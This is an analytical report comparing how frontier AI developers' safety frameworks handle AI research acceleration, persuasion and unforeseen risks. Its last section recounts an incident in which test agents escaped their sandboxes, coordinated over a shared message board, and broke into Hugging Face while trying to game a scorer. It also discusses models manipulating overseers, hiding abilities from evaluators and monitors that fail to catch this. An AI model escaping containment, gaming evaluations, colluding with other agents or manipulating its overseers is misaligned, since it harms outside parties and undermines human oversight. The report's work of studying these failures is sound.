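Model 2 was well short of 85%, but its lead over Mythos 5 depended heavily on the test. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, and 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

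Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

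METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published a broader study on the same day in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March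 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and much research is not well specified.

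Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

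Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The methods that would convince readers that research has sped up may also help competitors speed up theirs.

In the share prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with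 the prospectus, because the prospectus concerns the company's overall pace rather than a single model.

By contrast, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's AI research levels as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. In October, FutureSearch put the chance that Google would report reaching either level by late 2027 at roughly 30%. This does not necessarily mean that Google's research is less automated, because Google chooses its own test for "substantially" faster progress and METR's study covered only Anthropic.

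### Applying the test of capture

The risk-factor-based approach meets one of the three conditions for catching AI research acceleration more easily than the others, which is naming it as a route to catastrophe. In 2023, Shevlane et al. and OpenAI both listed AI research without having to describe the eventual catastrophe. Threat modelling can also identify this route, as Karnofsky showed with his tripwires in 2024. But Meta had no place for it until April 2026, when it began to accept the failure of a control mechanism as an outcome. A developer that requires a scenario to end in deaths or financial losses may leave the route out, because faster AI research leads to those harms only through some other danger.

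Measurement is harder for the factor-based approach, at least if evaluators test one model at a time. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, as mirrored online, describes the model as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend (Anthropic). Model 2 later scored 62.8% on a test where 85% was the level of concern, while the company's overall progress was approaching double its old pace. A model can speed up a researcher without replacing one, and thousands of copies of a mediocre assistant may change a company more than its test score would suggest.

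A more finely graded scale would have given some warning. The "high" autonomy level on OpenAI's 2023 scale, for example, required much less than replacing everyone. But even a good capability score leaves out how many copies of the model a company runs, how much computing power those copies have for experiments and how well staff use them. Developers also need to measure the speed of progress.

Measures of output, such as code volume, are easy to count but can overstate progress. Code is an input to progress, and a model can produce a lot of it without leading to a better model. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's figures that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More recently, staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times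 as productive, according to Cotra. By comparison, progress on AECI had only about doubled.

Threat modelling can also give a reason for setting a threshold at one level rather than another. If the concern is that models will become dangerous between two rounds of tests, a developer can calculate how much acceleration is too much. Suppose it tests every three months and its safety margin covers six months of progress at the old pace. Progress at twice that pace would use up the margin between tests, so the threshold should be a factor of two. If the margin covers only four months, the threshold should be about 1.3. Anthropic's policy contains no such calculation for its factor of two, and the general argument that faster research multiplies every risk would apply equally to a factor of 1.5 or 3.

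OpenAI has the strongest written rule on action, a promise to halt at the "Critical" level. But the lagging indicator for that level is five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months. A company that tripled its pace would not meet that indicator and might not meet the leading one. It would probably count as "High", where the main requirement is better protection against theft, which does not slow the company's own research. Google requires a safety case, and in 2025 it extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research levels. This matters because a model can accelerate research without any customer using it.

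Anthropic names AI research acceleration as a route to catastrophic harm, measures it in several ways and lists what it plans to do at the threshold. It plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to assess alignment systematically and improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards. It had launched the security projects by April, and in October it reported that it had met its goal for testing safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Mowshowitz thinks the measures would be insufficient even if Anthropic completed all of them.

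None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy does commit Anthropic to delaying development in some cases, but these depend on competitors. Anthropic must delay if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts as long as needed for Anthropic to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safety. Neither rule applies in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

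It is also unclear whether any current Anthropic model counts as "highly capable". Anthropic applies the term to a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and its guarantee of an outside review depends on that label. In November, Anthropic said that the company itself had met the threshold because of its pace and its expectations, but that its newest model had not. The threshold now applies to the company rather than to its models, while some of the consequences of crossing it still depend on the models.

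On paper, Anthropic's combined framework comes closest to capturing acceleration at the speed seen in 2026. OpenAI's has a stronger response to much faster acceleration. Meta's checkpoint triggers an investigation early but requires mitigations only if the harder tests support a "high" or "critical" rating.

### Is the threshold too vague, or the change too gradual?

One objection is that a threshold defined by the speed of progress cannot serve as a tripwire. There is no agreed unit of progress, and both the earlier pace and AI's contribution have to be estimated. METR had excellent access by the standards of the field, and its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could choose benchmarks that kept it below. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

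The change is also gradual, which makes this worse. When a model first completes a cyberattack on a test network, evaluators have a specific result to discuss. But research gets faster a little at a time, as engineers hand over more of their work, and there may be no day on which a company goes from 1.9 to 2. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Benchmark trends bend upwards only after the research behind the new models is finished.

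One reply is that Anthropic anticipated the delay by allowing itself to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. It used this provision in November. Forecasts are even easier to dispute than measurements, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, but a company that waited for certainty would decide months late.

Another reply is that an early warning does not need to be precise. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic calls the doubling a "potential early warning" and is most concerned about a runaway process in which effective compute grows 10³ to 10¹⁰ times in a year. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9 times a year, that would be roughly 3 to 10 years of progress in one. If the main danger is that far beyond a doubling, it matters little whether the warning comes when progress is 1.8 or 2.2 times as fast.

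This reply depends on how quickly a company would get from the warning to the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She warns that acceleration could compound extremely rapidly, because each improvement in the models speeds up the search for the next one. Her naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She has not shown that the trend will continue, and her argument depends on a simple model and a report whose key evidence is redacted. But if she is even partly right, the time it takes to go from 1.8 to 2.2 could be most of the time available to prepare.

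Developers could respond to a gradual change more easily if they set more thresholds. Anthropic's policy already suggests it "may be sensible" to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. For example, a company could test more often once its estimated pace of progress passed 1.3 times the baseline, bring in outside reviewers at 1.6 times and require a full safety argument at 2 times. A dispute over the exact number would then delay only one of these measures, and the company would have less to gain from winning it.

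The November declaration partly answers the objection, because Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold even though the threshold was vague and gradual and a record stock market listing was approaching. Its follow-up was less impressive. Zinner recounts that Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow the pace of improvement, but Anthropic's own policy did not require it to slow down.

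## Whether each approach catches persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework that September. The companies had similar models and could read the same research, but they differed mainly in how they decide which dangers belong in a framework.

Persuasion is hard to classify partly because it can play three roles. It can be the harm itself, as when a chatbot talks someone into giving up medical treatment. It can be a step in a different kind of attack, as when a criminal talks an employee into revealing a password. It can also be a slow influence on what voters believe, or on how much the people overseeing an AI system trust it.

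Threat scenarios catch persuasion best when it is a step in an attack. For example, the 2025 version of Meta's framework includes a fraud outcome, described as widespread economic damage to individuals or companies from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams. A scammer may chat with a victim for weeks before suggesting a fake investment, and the labour involved limits how many victims one gang can handle. A model could hold thousands of these conversations at once. The victims lose money immediately and investigators can count the losses, so the outcome fits Meta's criteria. If someone used the same model to turn people against a vaccine, Meta's fraud tests might detect some of the relevant skill, but its framework would give the company no reason to act.

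A general persuasion score reflects the skill behind all three roles, which also makes it hard to interpret. A model that advises ministers may be much more dangerous than one with the same score that answers questions about recipes. The score also measures how well a model persuades when told to, so a different test is needed to measure its propensity to try to win over its own supervisors.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

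OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. It believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it decided that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion. It did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. There is an argument on each side for all of them:

| Criterion | Why persuasion might fail | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Many human decisions separate a message from any deaths | Propaganda has helped to cause wars and massacres |
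| Measurable | A test before release reveals little about a real campaign | Experiments can measure changes in opinion |
| Severe | Few scenarios lead clearly to thousands of deaths | A misled public could make an epidemic much worse |
| Net new | Governments and advertisers already persuade millions | Nobody could previously afford millions of individual conversations |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Opinions change slowly and can change back | People may lose the will to correct the harm |

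Mowshowitz thinks the last criterion is the only technical explanation for the removal, but severity is at least as likely, because OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm. If severity was the reason, a well-argued scenario could bring persuasion back, whereas no evidence about the size of the harm would be enough if the reason was speed.

OpenAI also chose not to make persuasion a Research Category, the status it gave nuclear and radiological weapons, so it made no commitment under the framework to develop threat models or better tests for persuasion. This choice is harder to justify than removing persuasion from the main list.

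Before the change, OpenAI tested its models for persuasion. One test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Human judges compared the models' arguments with people's replies. In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI put its recent models at around the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. It rated o3-mini "medium" for persuasion, the highest level at which its rules then allowed release.

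According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse such as covert influence operations, and relies on its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, which help people trace where an image or video came from.

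These measures mostly concern what people do with a model after release. The Model Spec concerns the model's own behaviour, but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as partly a target and does not claim that current models always meet it. None of these measures requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

### Why Google added manipulation

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's manipulation threshold and tied it to the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" over a series of interactions, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google's cyber threshold has the same harm requirement.

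Google uses the speed of this kind of harm to decide how strong one safeguard should be, rather than whether the risk belongs in the framework, as OpenAI does. Its current framework mentions the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the possibility of social defences only as reasons against very costly protection from theft. Google recommends the same security level for this threshold as for its biological and cyber thresholds, and higher levels for its two AI research thresholds.

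Google's threshold covers only misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a model to manipulate others. For misuse thresholds, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model externally, but not before it uses the model internally. A model that gradually persuaded Google's engineers to relax their supervision would have to come under the separate level for stealth and situational awareness.

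The framework also does not list the "high stakes contexts". It has no earlier warning level for manipulation, although it introduced one for CBRN weapons in April 2026. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

### Voluntary policies and legal duties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no persuasion threshold. It focuses on the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research on societal impacts. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not explain why mass persuasion could not destabilise global systems.

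Anthropic's policy covers manipulation by the model itself. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, it wants developers to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence. These recommendations address slow influence on overseers more directly than Google's manipulation threshold does.

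According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company published a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It has tiers for evaluating models against several risks, including harmful manipulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as its own view of best practice even where that differs from regulation, has no threshold for manipulation.

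OpenAI has made a similar division. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines harmful manipulation as a risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than evaluations beforehand.

Both companies returned to manipulation partly because of EU policy. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the EU Code of Practice that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires providers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation. Its definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it applies to more than election propaganda.

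ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code's duty to develop risk scenarios. When that duty was introduced, there was no agreed way to carry it out for manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the European Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how companies should identify manipulation risk scenarios.

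### What the experiments measured

Researchers have good evidence that conversations with AI can change people's opinions. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a model that argued against it, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theory with the model durably reduced people's belief in it. Goldman and Kahn cite this beneficial result as an example of persuasive ability that is not necessarily dangerous.

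For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates, and measured their attitudes before and after. In the American experiment, the largest shift was about four times the effect earlier studies found for traditional political advertisements.

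In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them persuasive.

| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 2,190 Americans | Belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later |
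| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale; likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | Opposition voters moved about 10 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 people in Britain | The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points |

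Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 percentage points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common concern about propaganda, added less than one percentage point.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A developer that trained a model only to be more persuasive could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful.

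These results are a problem for any framework that applies only to frontier models. After persuasion training, a small open-weight model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024. A propagandist may not need the newest model, so holding back a very persuasive one could prevent little harm. The results also suggest that testing a model only with its ordinary training and instructions would underestimate what a determined user could do with it.

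Google DeepMind's studies are closer to what its manipulation threshold requires. Axios reported in September 2025, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) published the method in March 2026. Researchers measured each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group got information without AI, the second talked to a model that steered them towards a view but wasn't explicitly told to manipulate them, and the third talked to a model that was explicitly told to. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on their views, and explained the experiment's purpose.

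The studies involved about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. They measured both efficacy, meaning whether the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative techniques. Propensity did not reliably predict efficacy, so a developer that only counted manipulative techniques in transcripts could miss the more effective model. The studies also included a group without AI, which is useful because Google's threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

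In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes two scenarios, each scored by the share of 70 success criteria the model met. Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most of the operation. It could not manage networks of fake personas effectively, coordinate the delivery of content, or trick people on a large scale. The fully trained version refused both scenarios from the start and completed almost none of the tasks.

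Anthropic's test shows that a persuasion score can leave out much of what an influence campaign requires. Besides writing a convincing message, a campaign has to spread it through accounts that platforms can still detect and remove. But overcoming these remaining obstacles depends mostly on a model's autonomy, which has been improving quickly.

### From changed opinions to catastrophe

None of these experiments measured a catastrophe or anything close to one. A rough calculation shows what else would have to be true for the effects to change an election:

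lasting shift = share of voters reached × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a conversation moves support for a candidate by 10 points and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. Ten points is a high estimate, since Lin and colleagues found shifts of that size only among opposition voters in two of their three countries. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. If a campaign persuades 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, the overall shift is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, which would change only an extremely close result. If half of all voters regularly use an assistant with the same political slant, the shift is 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2 points, enough to change the winner in many countries.

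The model is equally persuasive in both cases, but its reach differs, and a developer cannot learn its reach by testing the model alone. This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion needs attention after release. Outsiders mostly lack information about reach, but a developer has it because it knows how many people use its products and can look for patterns in what they discuss.

The calculation probably overestimates the effect of a hostile campaign. Participants in experiments agree to read the arguments, whereas most voters would ignore a political chatbot, and rival campaigns can use models too. Even a changed election result does not meet most frameworks' definition of a catastrophe. Assessors would still have to show how the new government's decisions led to mass deaths or economic collapse, and how likely those decisions were.

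To influence its overseers, a model might need to convince only the two or three people who decide whether an alarming test result is a false alarm. These people are experts and may be suspicious, but they may also work with the model every day for months and come to rely on its judgement. An average shift in opinion among British adults discussing politics is therefore poor evidence of how easily a model could persuade them. Researchers would need experiments in which a model tries to talk trained evaluators out of a correct finding.

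### Can the harm wait?

Some critics understate the case for handling persuasion outside a safety framework. Goldman and Kahn quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher who thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack. Doctors, teachers and campaigners also need to persuade people, and a safeguard that made a model generally unconvincing would make it less useful to them.

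If a harm builds up slowly, a developer can respond while it is still small by closing the accounts behind an influence operation, changing the model's instructions, or retraining the model. No comparable response is available once a pathogen has been released. A framework that can stop a product launch should arguably concentrate on harms that can't be corrected once they have begun.

Mowshowitz agrees that there is a good reason to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it begins. But he objects that persuasion could prevent the correction, because "you (and others) would be persuaded not to" undo the harm. If an assistant gradually convinced many of its users that warnings about AI were propaganda from its competitors, regulators could still restrict the product in principle, but they would face angry voters, and some regulators might use the assistant themselves.

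He also points out a measurement problem at the top of OpenAI's old scale. A model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything could presumably convince its evaluators that it was harmless. Testing at that point would be too late, so a developer would need to have followed the trend from much lower levels.

This is a good argument against assuming that every slow harm is reversible, but the experiments do not show a model with that kind of power. The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study faded by more than half within a month, and people in the real world also hear opposing arguments. Mowshowitz thinks correction becomes difficult well below the most extreme level. He may be right, but so far he has offered a plausible mechanism and no estimate of when it would start.

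In Goldman and Kahn's article, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that OpenAI's decision ignored context, since persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. An average effect can hide serious harm to such groups. Still, most of her examples are reasons to protect particular users better, and a threshold for catastrophes would be a clumsy way to do that.

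Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more descriptive than critical. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators, or address it through its existing rules on model development and use. He also called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue". The studies by Lin and by Hackenburg, published later that year, settled part of this dispute by making it hard to deny that models can change political opinions, but they did not show how often this happens outside experiments.

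Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models get closer to posing it. OpenAI's timing fits this concern, because its models were already outperforming most human writers on ChangeMyView. However, the old rules still allowed those models to be released, so OpenAI did not remove the persuasion category in order to release a blocked model.

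OpenAI's reliance on provenance standards may be the weakest part of its position. These standards could help people recognise a fake video but would do little about a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. Participants in both Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments knew they were talking to AI.

### Applying the test of capture

The current documents meet the three conditions for capture to very different degrees:

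| Document | Names it | Measures it | Requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Only inside other risks, as social engineering or deception | Not separately | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Yes | No tiers; mainly monitoring after release | Only if OpenAI judges the overall remaining risk unacceptable |
| Google, version 3.1 | Yes, as misuse | Studies with human participants | Safety case before external release |
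| Anthropic, scaling policy | Only as manipulation by the model itself | Evidence about propensities | No threshold for persuasion |
| Anthropic, compliance framework | Yes | Capability tiers | Sets out mitigations |
| Meta, version 2 | Only as fraud | Tests for fraud | Mitigations if the rating is "high" |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Scenarios and tiers that each provider develops | Further mitigation until the risk is acceptable |

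Among the companies' main frameworks, Google's comes closest to catching persuasion. It has a named threshold, a credible way to measure persuasion and a required response. The studies measure how far a model changes attitudes and behaviour, but Google has not published how large a change counts as "substantial", or how it would estimate severe harm from that change. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether the same 10-point shift crosses the threshold.

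OpenAI's 2023 framework, as written, also met all three conditions, and it did not require assessors to specify which election or public health campaign would be harmed. But its definition of "high", a "country-wide change agent", was even harder to test than Google's threshold, so the rule might have been difficult to apply.

Google derives its thresholds from paths to severe harm and still includes manipulation, so the difference between OpenAI and Google is not simply that one uses threat models and the other uses risk factors. As with Karnofsky's tripwires, the filters matter more than the starting point. A company can include or omit a requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, whether it starts from outcomes or capabilities. OpenAI started from capabilities and added this requirement in 2025.

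OpenAI could cover persuasion without returning to a single pre-release score. If monitoring is the better method, OpenAI could publish triggers based on its findings. For example, it could promise an outside review whenever an influence operation using its models reached a certain number of people, or whenever a sample of conversations showed a consistent political slant. It could set a separate trigger for attempts by a model to manipulate its evaluators, and require a response before the model is used more widely inside the company. OpenAI is currently rewriting its framework and could add such rules now.

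## How each approach handles routes nobody foresaw

Experts had described AI research acceleration and persuasion long before developers decided whether to include them in their frameworks, but a developer cannot make that decision about a danger nobody has thought of. Neither a list of threat scenarios nor a list of risk factors shows what is missing from it. This is the completeness problem, and better tests for the listed dangers do not solve it.

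Suppose a developer's list covers 90% of the harm its model could be expected to do, and its safeguards prevent 95% of the harm on the list but none of the rest. The share of the original harm that remains is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145

or 14.5%, and more than two-thirds of this comes from dangers that are not on the list. Improving the safeguards from 95% to 99% would only reduce the total to 10.9%. A real developer is worse off, because it does not know whether its list covers 90% of the harm or 50%.

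### How older industries allow for gaps

Engineers in older industries assume that they have missed something. Collman, Rogero and Brewer describe several ways of allowing for this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Petroleum companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks that nobody had formally documented, so that managers can either accept or reduce them. Nuclear operators use robust and redundant safeguards, so a plant can often recover even from several unprecedented failures at once. For example, a reactor's containment building helps hold in radioactive material regardless of which fault released it. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would consider stopping.

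Redundancy is the most useful of these ideas for the completeness problem, because a good barrier can work against a failure nobody predicted. Meta applies similar reasoning when it treats the failure of a control mechanism as an outcome.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear engineering is limited because engineers in those fields learned much of what they know from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives several reasons why AI developers may not be able to do the same. The first accident could be irreversible, and dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards. A model may also hide its abilities from evaluators, which mechanical parts such as pumps cannot do.

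### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

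Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found online to run code on Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories.

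The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Experts at a threat modelling workshop would have been unlikely to write a scenario in which a model attacks another company because it wrongly expects such a check.

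Some agents recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join. The investigators' figures are approximate because they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts.

### What OpenAI's framework covered

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework came close to naming this danger. Its "High" cybersecurity level includes a warning that a model with long-range autonomy could bypass safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" (OpenAI). Its Research Category on undermining safeguards is also relevant. Both describe general abilities, and they fit the incident better than a detailed scenario about bioterrorists or ransomware would have.

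The framework's list of factors was incomplete too. It included collusion between a model and the models overseeing it, but neither it nor Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine capabilities had a category for cooperation among many agents working on separate tasks. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so testing a single agent would have underestimated the danger.

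ExploitGym measured the models' capability, but the incident also depended on their propensity to attack something other than the assigned target. OpenAI built a test for this propensity only after the incident, and found that the propensity could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. Removing safeguards to measure a model's full ability can therefore make the measurement more dangerous.

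The framework was weakest in the action it required. For a model with "High" cyber capability, it required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", and METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, but this was a test and may not count as a deployment. OpenAI's governance framework covered loss of control, but it applied to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

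OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It had concentrated them on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, which it considered riskier. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

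An alert might not have been enough anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The technical report from OpenAI gives the details:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not realise how significant this was |
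| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level access | OpenAI fixed known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

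Staff had therefore seen the main elements of the incident before the breach, although nobody had predicted the whole sequence. A simple rule to stop a test after any unauthorised internet access until someone explains the access would have required action in May. Staff could apply that rule without a threat scenario or an autonomy score.

### Astra and the rewritten rules

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its next model, Astra, which had not been involved in the incident. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and called for an approach that goes beyond it. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results,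 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI also now requires its monitors to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The coverage requirement is close to a risk-factor-based rule, since it depends on general capability and access to tools rather than on a particular scenario. The drawback of such broad coverage is the extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored.

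On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

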